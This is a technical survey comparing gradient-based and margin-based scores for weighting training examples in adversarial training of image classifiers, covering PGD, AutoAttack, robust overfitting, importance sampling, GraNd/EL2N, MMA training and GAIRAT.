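# Gradient-based versus margin-based criteria for weighting examples in adversarial training

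## Adversarial training and the ways an example can be made to count more

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training makes classifiers, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool by generating such changes during training and fitting the network to the altered images under their original labels. The standard form weights every training example equally. Many later methods instead weight each example by a score, usually computed from the size of its gradient or from its margin (roughly, its closeness to the boundary between two classes).

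Adversarial training favored hard cases from early on. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared it to hard example mining because, among all the slightly noisy versions of an input, it trains on the ones that the model finds hardest to classify. This determines which version of each input to use, but not which inputs matter most. Importance scores are an attempt to answer that second question.

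### The objective and the attack inside it

A classifier with C classes turns an input x into C raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the cross-entropy loss compares those probabilities with the label y:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the label is the top-scoring class and 2.41 if it is the lowest-scoring one.

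Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average. For a training set of n examples, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

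Here $f_\theta$ is the network, δ is the perturbation, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The perturbation budget ε caps that change, often at 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network.

For a deep network the inner problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute in reasonable time, so the standard approach approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the original input, or at a random point near it, and repeats the step

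$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\, \ell(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient is with respect to the input, and its sign shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss. Each value moves by α in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any value that is more than ε from the original. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a common setting of ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so four steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit. The network then updates its parameters θ using the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, computed at the perturbed input.

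Mądry and colleagues tested this approximation by restarting PGD 100,000 times around each of a handful of test images. The attack ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that PGD rarely misses a much worse perturbation that another gradient-based search would find, though it doesn't rule out isolated ones.

### What the attacks measure

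Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an attack can only establish an upper bound on robustness. The choice of attack therefore matters, because a weak one leaves the bound too high to be useful.

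PGD accuracy normally means accuracy against PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the loss. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant causes this without changing any predictions. One model for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour images in ten classes) kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% against a broader set of attacks.

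The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack uses the logits directly. It originally searched for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Comparisons of training methods, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, instead limit it to the same fixed perturbation budget as PGD. The usual CW loss is $-z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i$, which is positive when a wrong class has a higher logit than the labelled class.

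AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy and the other a logit difference that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. FAB looks for a minimal perturbation, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the gap exceeded ten percentage points. A gain that appears under PGD but disappears under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

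Robust error also depends on when in training it is measured. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 model whose robust test error against ten-step PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. The robust loss on the training set kept falling throughout. They called this pattern robust overfitting and also found it on three other image datasets. Keeping the best early checkpoint brought plain adversarial training level with TRADES, a more elaborate method with a reported robust error of 43.4%. A weighting scheme that beats only the last epoch of its baseline may therefore offer no improvement over early stopping.

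### The case for unequal treatment

The usual argument starts from model capacity, the complexity of the functions that a network can fit. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying unperturbed inputs, because the decision boundary must stay outside a box around each point. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reported that networks able to fit every unperturbed training image had difficulty reaching zero error on perturbed ones within 100 epochs (passes through the data). Adding many more parameters lowered that error only modestly.

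If capacity is scarce, it seems wasteful to divide it evenly among examples. Zhang and colleagues call an example "guarded" when it lies far from the decision boundary and attacks on it rarely succeed, and "attackable" when it lies close. Guarded examples become more numerous as training proceeds, and under equal weights they can outweigh the attackable ones. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) similarly argues that PGD wastes computation, because it takes as many steps on examples the model already classifies with confidence, where they bring little benefit, as on doubtful ones.

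Zhang and colleagues argue that the method needs explicit weights on top of the loss, even though examples near the boundary already have larger losses, because a model trained on loss-maximising inputs learns to prevent large losses.

The capacity argument is weaker for robust overfitting, which Zhang and colleagues also attribute to the large number of guarded examples. Rice and colleagues varied the size of the network and found that this did not eliminate the overfitting. A shortage of capacity can explain why robust training error stays high, but it is harder to see how it explains a test error that rises while the fit to the training set is still improving.

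### Four things a score can control

A score can determine the weight on an example's loss, the example's chance of entering a training batch, whether the attack perturbs it, or whether it stays in the training set. These uses change the objective in different ways, though papers often describe all of them as "focusing on important examples".

Loss weighting is the most direct. Zhang and colleagues' method, GAIRAT, multiplies each term of the outer average by a weight $\omega_i \ge 0$:

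$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\, \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i), y_i\big), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i = 1$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the perturbed input. Because the weights average one, extra weight for one example has to come from others. In practice GAIRAT normalises within each batch, so an example's effective weight also depends on which others happen to be in the batch with it.

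Sampling can look like the same thing by another route, and with one extra factor it is not. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, draw example i from N examples with probability $q_i$ and multiply its gradient $g_i$ by $1/(Nq_i)$. The average update is then

$$\sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{1}{Nq_i}\, g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i$$

which is the average under uniform sampling. Kutsuna (2025), in *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training*, states the result for any positive sampling weights: the expected gradient stays put and only its variance changes. Both papers deal with ordinary training, but the algebra does not depend on where the gradients come from, so it holds equally for gradients at perturbed inputs.

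Suppose a model has one parameter and three training examples. A and B are easy and each have gradient 3, while C is hard and has gradient −3. According to some score, C should count four times as much as A or B.

| Example | Gradient | Sampling probability q | Factor 1/(3q) | Corrected gradient | Loss weight | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/6 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 1/6 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
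| C | −3 | 2/3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −6 |
| Average | 1 | | | 1 (weighted by q) | 1 | −1 |

Equal treatment gives an average gradient of 1, so gradient descent lowers the parameter. Corrected sampling also gives 1, because C is drawn four times as often as A but each draw of C moves the parameter only a quarter as far as a draw of A. Loss weighting gives −1, so gradient descent raises the parameter. Sampling with the same probabilities but without the correction also gives −1 (3/6 + 3/6 − 6/3), so it is equivalent to loss weighting on average.

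Corrected sampling is meant to speed up training towards the same goal, but it helps only if the chosen probabilities reduce the variance. Here the variance of a single draw rises from 8 to 12.5, because C's gradient isn't longer than the others.

It is less certain than the table suggests that loss weights alter the finished model. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights had a clear effect early in ordinary training, but that it faded with further epochs. For most of the weight ratios they tried, between 256:1 and 1:256, the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning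 on Dataset Shift* (2025), came to the same conclusion. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical account of the fading for models that can classify all the training data correctly. Adversarially trained networks seldom do so on perturbed inputs, which gives some reason to expect weights to keep more of their influence there, though experiments on ordinary training cannot settle the question.

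A score can also decide which examples the attack perturbs. Ye and colleagues run PGD on a quarter of each batch and add an ordinary loss over the whole batch at the unperturbed inputs, so the remaining examples still contribute to training, but only in unperturbed form. They sample the quarter with probabilities that depend on the score and apply no 1/(Nq) correction, so high-scoring examples count more in the adversarial part of the loss, much as they would with explicit weights. An earlier method, from *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023), runs a simple attack on every training example to find the vulnerable ones, then uses adversarial training only on those.

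The bluntest way to weight an example is to remove it from training, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), a method for ordinary training, trains two networks side by side. In every batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest losses and passes them to the other, which learns only from those. The share of examples left out grows over the first ten epochs until it matches the estimated share of wrong labels. Co-teaching drops high-loss examples because Han and colleagues expect many hard cases to be mislabeled, whereas GAIRAT gives hard cases more weight.

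### Clean data, noisy data and two meanings of "clean"

Training data is clean if all its labels are correct and noisy if some are wrong. Researchers usually make noisy data by corrupting the labels of a clean dataset at a chosen rate r. Symmetric flipping spreads the errors evenly across the C classes, so an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − r and takes each other label with probability r/(C − 1). Pair flipping gives all the mislabelled examples from one class the label of a single neighbouring class, to imitate annotators who confuse two similar categories. *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses both types of noise in adversarial training.

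Pair flipping is much harder to learn from than symmetric noise at similar rates. With five classes and 50% symmetric noise, half of a class's examples keep the true label and each wrong label gets 12.5%. With 45% pair noise, 55% keep the true label and a single wrong label gets the other 45%. In Han and colleagues' tests on the MNIST handwritten digits, an ordinary network reached 66.05% test accuracy under 50% symmetric noise and 56.52% under 45% pair noise.

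The same stated noise rate can produce different fractions of wrong labels. As *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes, a random flip may or may not be allowed to land back on the true label. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 40% makes 36% of labels wrong if this is allowed and 40% if it is not.

"Clean" has two meanings in this literature. Zhu and colleagues use it for correctly labelled examples, while Rice and colleagues and Ye and colleagues use it for unperturbed inputs. Ye and colleagues' "clean training" is training without any attack. "Label noise" is also ambiguous. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses it for the mismatch that arises when a perturbed input inherits the label of the original, even if every original label was right. Here "clean" and "noisy" refer only to the labels in the training set, and "unperturbed"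 describes an input that no attack has changed.

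## Scoring examples by the size of their gradients

The length of an example's parameter gradient shows how far that example alone would move the model in one step of gradient descent. Sampling in proportion to this length is provably the best choice for reducing noise in the updates. The case for using gradient length to decide which examples to keep or emphasise is weaker.

### The lowest-variance way to sample

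Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the parameters, and μ the average of these gradients over all N examples. Corrected sampling, with probabilities $q_i$ and updates $g_i/(Nq_i)$, keeps the average update at μ. The variance of a single draw, summed over all parameters, is

$$V(q) = \sum_i q_i \left\|\frac{g_i}{Nq_i}\right\|^2 - \|\mu\|^2$$

Only the first term depends on q. It is the mean square of the corrected gradient's length, and a mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean. The mean length is the same for every choice of q, because the $q_i$ cancel:

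$$\sum_i q_i \frac{\|g_i\|}{Nq_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|g_i\| \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(q) \ge \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|g_i\|\Big)^2 - \|\mu\|^2$$

The variance reaches this minimum when every corrected gradient has the same length, which happens when $q_i$ is proportional to $\|g_i\|$. Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015) give the full proof in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*. They also point out that this optimum depends on measuring noise as the sum of the individual parameters' variances, and that another measure would have a different optimum.

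Compared with uniform sampling, sampling by gradient length reduces the variance of the estimate by the variance of the gradient lengths across the dataset. In the earlier table all three gradients had length 3, so uniform sampling was already optimal. Suppose instead that C's gradient is −9. The average gradient is then −1, and uniform sampling has a variance of 32. Sampling by length draws A and B with probability 1/5 each and C with probability 3/5. The corrected gradients become 5, 5 and −5, which differ only in direction, and the variance falls to 24.

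Katharopoulos and Fleuret show that the expected progress towards the best parameters in one step equals the progress of full-batch gradient descent minus the squared learning rate times the variance of the gradient estimate, so reducing the variance speeds up training. Sampling by gradient norm helps little early in training, because the gradients of all examples have roughly equal norms.

None of this concerns robustness or label quality. A gradient can be long because the image is difficult or because the label is wrong, and the proof applies equally to both cases. Faster training also doesn't guarantee a better model. Alain and colleagues trained a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, 50 times with each method. Importance sampling lowered the training loss faster, but its test error was 7.56%, compared with 7.54% for ordinary sampling. They suspect that the extra noise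 in ordinary sampling regularised the model. If so, faster fitting is of doubtful benefit in adversarial training, which is prone to robust overfitting.

The guarantee also disappears without the full correction. In *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2017), the sampling probability is proportional to the loss $\ell_i$, and the correction is $1/(Nq_i^k)$ for some k up to 1. The expected update is then proportional to

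$$\sum_i \ell_i^{\,1-k}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i \;\propto\; \nabla_\theta \sum_i \ell_i^{\,2-k}$$

With k = 1 this is the usual average loss. With no correction (k = 0) it is the average squared loss, and lower values of k put more emphasis on the worst-fitted example. On CIFAR-10, k = 0.5 gave a test error of 7.44% after 150 epochs, versus 7.77% for the unbiased version and 7.97% for uniform sampling. The gain is small and was measured over three runs of ordinary training. Variance reduction alone cannot explain it, because the biased version minimizes a different objective.

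### GraNd and EL2N

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, used gradient length to decide which examples to keep. Their GraNd score is the expected norm of an example's parameter gradient at training step t:

$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_t}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x),y)\big\|_2$$

The expectation is over random factors in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the batches. In practice, they averaged over ten independent runs.

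Paul and colleagues justify this score by bounding each example's influence. Removing example j from a gradient step changes the rate of decrease of any other example's loss by at most $c\|g_j\|$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of example j and c does not depend on j. An example with a small gradient therefore has little influence in that step. They acknowledge in a footnote that an example with a large gradient may also have little influence, because large gradients can cancel one another.

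Computing the whole gradient for every example is expensive, and the EL2N score avoids it. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits gives a simple result:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k, \qquad e = p - y$$

Here y is the one-hot label, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and e is the error vector. EL2N is the expected length of e. If the last layer computes its logits as $z = Wh + b$ from a vector of features h, the gradient for its weights is the error vector times the features:

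$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = e\,h^{\top}, \qquad \Big\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W}\Big\| = \|e\|\,\|h\|$$

Take the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the previous section and the features h = (1, 2), which have length 2.24. If the label is class 1, the weight gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.33\\0.24\\0.09\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.33 & -0.67\\ 0.24 & 0.49\\ 0.09 & 0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

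Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this matrix, which raises the logit of class 1 and lowers the other two. The scores for each possible label are:

| Label | Error vector | Length of error vector | Last-layer gradient norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Class 2 | (0.67, −0.76, 0.09) | 1.01 | 2.26 | 1.41 |
| Class 3 | (0.67, 0.24, −0.91) | 1.15 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

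EL2N leaves out the features. If an image labelled class 1 had the same logits but features three times as long, its gradient norm would be 2.85, the largest of all, while its error vector would still have length 0.42. EL2N approximates the gradient norm of the whole network well when the gradients of the different logits are roughly perpendicular and similar in size across classes and examples. Paul and colleagues found that the approximation became accurate after a few epochs.

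### What pruning by these scores showed

Paul and colleagues used ordinary training in all their experiments. They scored the examples early, discarded some, and trained networks from scratch on the rest. With EL2N scores from the first few epochs, they could discard the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they could discard a quarter and lose no more than about one percentage point. Accuracy dropped sharply when they discarded much more, perhaps because the few remaining hard examples no longer covered the range of images in the test set.

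The highest-scoring examples were not the most valuable. Paul and colleagues trained on 40% of CIFAR-10 and varied which part of the ranking it came from. Accuracy rose as they moved this window towards higher scores, until it included the very top. The best window excluded about 500 of the highest-scoring images out of 50,000, and it excluded more when they randomised 10% of the labels. When they kept half the data, dropping the top scorers no longer helped on clean data.

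The 2021 version reported that GraNd worked even before any training, but Andreas Kirsch traced this result to a software bug, and the corrected paper withdraws the claim. The correction makes sense because an untrained network has learned nothing about the labels, so its expected gradient norm shouldn't depend on them.

The earlier paper *Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* (Vodrahalli, Li and Malik, 2018) also found outliers among the longest gradients. It ranked images by gradient norm at the end of training, using only the last layer's weights for the smaller datasets. On MNIST, training on the highest-ranked images worked better than training on a random subset once the subset exceeded about 3% of the data. For smaller subsets, skipping the top 5% of the ranking first worked better. The paper found much less redundancy in CIFAR-10 than Paul and colleagues later did. The CIFAR-10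 images with the longest gradients also overlapped only partly between networks, whereas Paul and colleagues could use averaged EL2N scores from one architecture to prune data for another. Averaging over ten runs probably explains some of the difference, since it removes effects specific to individual models.

### Parameter gradients, input gradients and direction

"Gradient-based" can refer to different measurements. The parameter-gradient norm, $\|\nabla_\theta \ell\|$, measures how strongly an example influences the parameter update. The input-gradient norm, $\|\nabla_x \ell\|$, measures how quickly the loss changes as the image changes, so it is closer to what an attacker exploits. To a first approximation, an attack that may change each pixel by up to ε can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries.

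A linear classifier, $z = Wx + b$, makes the relationship clear:

$$\|\nabla_W \ell\| = \|e\|\,\|x\|, \qquad \|\nabla_x \ell\| = \|W^{\top} e\|$$

The parameter gradient and the input gradient both contain the error vector, so both shrink to zero as the model becomes certain of the labelled class. But one can be zero when the other is not. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have identical weights, and the model splits its probability evenly between them on an image labelled class 1. The error vector is (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The parameter gradient has length $0.71\|x\|$, while the input gradient is zero, because no small change to the image favours one of the two classes over the other. Either norm can be used to select data, but evidence for one does not carry over to the other. Paul and colleagues left open how their scores relate to Variance of Gradients, a difficulty score that tracks changes in pixel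 gradients over training.

Alignment compares the direction of an example's parameter gradient with that of the batch average $\bar g$:

$$\cos(g_i,\bar g) = \frac{g_i^{\top}\bar g}{\|g_i\|\,\|\bar g\|}$$

Multiplying $g_i$ by ten leaves the alignment unchanged. In the original three-example table, the gradients of A, B and C were 3, 3 and −3, so all three have the same norm, but A and B have alignment 1 and C has alignment −1. For a small learning rate η, a step on example i alone lowers the average loss of the batch by about $\eta\, g_i^{\top}\bar g$. The length of $g_i$ limits the size of this effect, and its direction determines whether the step lowers or raises that loss.

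Vodrahalli and colleagues justified ranking examples by gradient length with the triangle inequality, which says that the length of a sum of gradients is at most the sum of their lengths. Perpendicular gradients make this bound loose, although they argued that it should be fairly tight because gradients in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For 64 perpendicular gradients of length 1, the sum has length 8 while the bound is 64. Their measurements are better support, since the length of the sum and the bound rose together across random ImageNet batches. This shows that batches with longer individual gradients tend to produce larger updates, but not that each long gradient points in a useful direction.

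Some methods use both the length and the direction of each example's gradient. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) looks for a small weighted subset whose summed gradient is as close as possible to that of the whole training set. An example with a long gradient adds little to such a subset if other examples in it already have gradients pointing the same way.

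### Original or perturbed input

In adversarial training, each example has a parameter gradient at the original input and another at the perturbed one. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the perturbation that maximises the loss, with that perturbation held fixed. Under the variance result, the optimal scores are therefore gradient norms at the perturbed inputs. Norms at the original inputs are optimal for estimating the gradient for ordinary training.

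The theorem holds only approximately here because, as Dolatabadi and colleagues note, common network components have discontinuous gradients and PGD does not find the exact maximum. The TRADES objective adds the loss at the original input to a penalty on the difference between the predictions at the original and adversarial inputs, so computing its gradient requires both inputs.

The choice of input affects easy and hard examples differently. In a two-class linear model, the error on an example with score d in favour of its label is $1-\sigma(d)$, where σ is the logistic function. An attack that lowers every score by 1 has these effects:

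| Example | Score before attack | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Near the boundary | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| Confidently wrong | −5 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the contrast between the first two rows in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They show that an attack widens the gap in gradient norm between hard and easy examples under certain conditions, including that the hard example is correctly classified and the budget is limited. The theorem does not cover the last row, where the error is already near its maximum.

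They also checked this on CIFAR-10, comparing the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images for models trained with perturbation budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 pixel steps. The average EL2N score of the hard images rose sharply with the budget, while that of the easy images stayed small and changed little. In the model trained with the largest budget, the gap between scores at the original and perturbed inputs was also larger for the hard images. The same formula therefore gives hard examples a larger share of the weight when it is computed at perturbed inputs. We cannot tell from the averages whether the order of individual examples changes. In the linear model, the attack cannot change their order by error because it lowers every margin by the same amount, but in a deep network it could.

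### The cost of per-example gradients

Standard backpropagation returns the sum of the gradients in a batch, which is all an ordinary update needs. Running each example separately gives each example's gradient norm, but it gives up the speed of processing the batch in parallel. Katharopoulos and Fleuret found that, on MNIST, sampling by exact gradient norm took more than 100 times as long as sampling by loss.

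Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, gives an exact shortcut for fully connected layers. In each such layer, as in the last-layer example above, one example's weight gradient is the product of two vectors: the layer's input h and the gradient $\bar z$ with respect to its output. A single backward pass over the batch already produces both for every example, so the squared norm for the whole network is

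$$\|g_i\|^2 = \sum_{\text{layers } l} \|\bar z_i^{(l)}\|^2\,\|h_i^{(l-1)}\|^2$$

The extra work is negligible for wide layers. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions, so their gradient is a sum of such products and the formula fails. Alain and colleagues therefore used a fully connected network, although they knew a convolutional one would classify the images better.

For other networks, Katharopoulos and Fleuret derived an upper bound on the full norm that uses the gradient at the last layer's outputs and needs only a forward pass. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, sampling probabilities based on this bound had a total squared error of 0.002 relative to the ideal probabilities, compared with 0.017 for those based on the loss. Sampling by loss even increased the variance, especially at the start of training.

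This result undercuts their 2017 argument that the loss is a good substitute for the gradient norm. The earlier proof used the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities, which grows without limit as the loss does. The gradient with respect to the logits is the error vector, whose length cannot exceed √2. In the three-class table, changing the label from class 2 to class 3 raises the loss by 71% but the length of the error vector by only 14%. Sampling by loss therefore draws the worst-fitted examples too often. The loss and the gradient norm agree well only when the loss is small, which matches the pattern in the 2018 measurements.

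More recent methods reuse old scores. Kutsuna's 2025 method records the length of the logit gradient whenever an example appears in a batch, and samples by a moving average of these values plus their moving standard deviation. It then flattens the probabilities so that no example is likely to appear more than once in a batch. In ordinary training on clothing images, small photographs and chest X-rays, this consistently reduced the variance. In *Through the telecom lens* (2025), Bothe, Saffar and colleagues average full gradient norms over every epoch of a training run and then retrain on the highest-scoring examples. On mobile internet traffic in Milan, 68% of the examples were enough to match the full dataset. The scores require a complete training run, so the method saves computation only if the network needs retraining later.

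Fresh scores take much more computation in adversarial training. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, scoring an example in ordinary training takes about a third as long as a full update. With ten-step PGD, each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the attack and the final forward pass take up 31/33 of an update's computing time. Scoring a large pool of perturbed images and discarding most of them would take almost as long as training on the whole pool. Dolatabadi and colleagues have to attack the entire training set each time they select a subset, and they limit the computation by reselecting only at long intervals, typically of more than 15 epochs.

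## Scoring examples by their distance from the decision boundary

The most direct measure of an example's margin is its distance from the decision boundary in input space, because an attacker has to cover that distance. Finding it takes a separate search for every image, so most weighting methods use a substitute that needs less computation, either the number of steps an attack needs or a difference between the model's outputs.

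### Distance in the input space

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin as the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{j\ne y} z_j(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta)$$

The shortest successful perturbation, δ*, is the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it, and d is its length. An attack with budget ε can succeed only if d is at most ε. If the model already misclassifies the original input, d is zero, so it cannot distinguish a near miss from a confident error.

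Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training enlarges the distance for each correctly classified example until it reaches a cap, $d_{\max}$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; c\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j),y_j\big)$$

The constant c balances the two parts. Backpropagation does not directly give the gradient of d, because d comes from a search whose result depends on the parameters. Ding and colleagues prove that reducing the loss at x + δ*, with a suitable step size, increases d. The one-dimensional case shows why. Moving away from x raises the highest wrong logit relative to the labelled one until the two are equal at the boundary. An update that lowers the loss at that point makes the model classify it correctly, which moves the boundary further from x.

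Each training step first separates the examples the model classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. Misclassified examples enter the loss unperturbed. For each correctly classified example, the algorithm runs PGD with the perturbation length it saved when it last processed that example. If the attack succeeds, a bisection search moves back along the same direction to find where the prediction changes. If it fails, the search continues outwards up to a limit. The algorithm saves the new length and trains on the boundary point if the length is below $d_{\max}$. Ding and colleagues also add an ordinary loss on the original inputs, which makes up a third of the total. Without it, the loss became so flat around each input that PGD had trouble finding δ*.

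MMA training mainly changes how far the attack moves each example. It weights examples only at the cap, where an example's perturbed version drops out of the loss.

The same analysis suggests that when a fixed budget ε is smaller than an example's margin, adversarial training raises a lower bound on that margin. When ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may stay the same or shrink. Ding and colleagues checked this on 500 random CIFAR-10 training images, measuring perturbations by their Euclidean length. At the end of training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for MMA training with a cap of 3. Fixed-budget training also pushed some margins beyond 2.5, which brought no further benefit at that budget. This is good evidence that using the same budget for every example leaves many hard examples close to the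 decision boundary, though it comes from one pair of models and only from training images.

The theory also predicts that a large budget works better if it grows gradually. With a fixed pixel budget of 24/255, standard accuracy was 10.90%, about the same as guessing. Increasing the budget from zero over the first 50 epochs raised standard accuracy to 58.36%.

### Counting attack steps

GAIRAT avoids the extra search by using the attack that adversarial training already runs. Its score κ is the number of PGD steps the attack needs to cause an error. In the algorithm given in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, κ starts at zero and increases by one before each of the K steps if the model still predicts the correct label. An example that the model misclassifies without perturbation has κ = 0, and one that withstands the whole attack has κ = K, usually 10.

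Zhang and colleagues treat κ times the step size α as an approximate distance to the boundary, but the approximation is loose for large κ. With steps of 2/255, κ = 10 would correspond to a distance of 20/255, but the attack cannot move a pixel by more than 8/255. A large κ therefore reflects the length of the search inside the permitted box more than the distance to the boundary.

GAIRAT allows any weight function that does not increase with κ, and Zhang and colleagues leave the best choice as an open question. Their main one is

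$$w(x,y)=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa(x,y)/K)\big)}{2}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. Lowering λ concentrates the weight on the examples with the smallest κ, and as λ grows towards infinity the weights become equal. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0 in their main comparison on a large network and λ = −1 in several others.

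The table shows the weights for K = 10, before and after rescaling to an average of one. Of the 128 examples in the batch, 32 have κ = 0, 32 have κ = 5 and 64 have κ = 10.

| κ | Raw weight, λ = 0 | Rescaled, λ = 0 | Raw weight, λ = −1 | Rescaled, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 2.67 | 0.9997 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.119 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 |

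With λ = 0, an example at κ = 0 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one at κ = 10. The function therefore practically removes half of this batch from the loss. Zhang and colleagues also tried a linear function, $1-\kappa/(K+1)$, which gives weights of 1, 0.55 and 0.09 at the same three points. The tanh version did better against 20-step PGD.

All weights equal one during an initial burn-in period, because the boundary of an untrained network is a poor guide to which examples are hard. The burn-in lasted 30 of 100 epochs in one experiment and 60 of 120 in another. A longer burn-in made the results more like those of plain adversarial training.

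### Two objections to the step count

Wang and colleagues, who developed a rival method called MAIL, object first that κ takes too few values. With ten steps there are only eleven, and the highest one is ambiguous. They found that some CIFAR-10 images with κ = 10 were not safe. This is partly because the printed algorithm makes its last check before the tenth step, so an image that fails on the tenth step gets the same score as one that never fails, and both receive almost no weight.

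The second objection is that κ depends on the path of the attack. Two attacks can start and end at the same points but cross the boundary after different numbers of steps. An attack can also get stuck. In one case that Wang and colleagues report, a 50-step PGD attack almost stopped making progress at step 14 without having caused an error, so the image scored κ = 50 and looked very robust. A version of PGD that uses momentum and searches for a good step size kept increasing the loss and succeeded at step 15.

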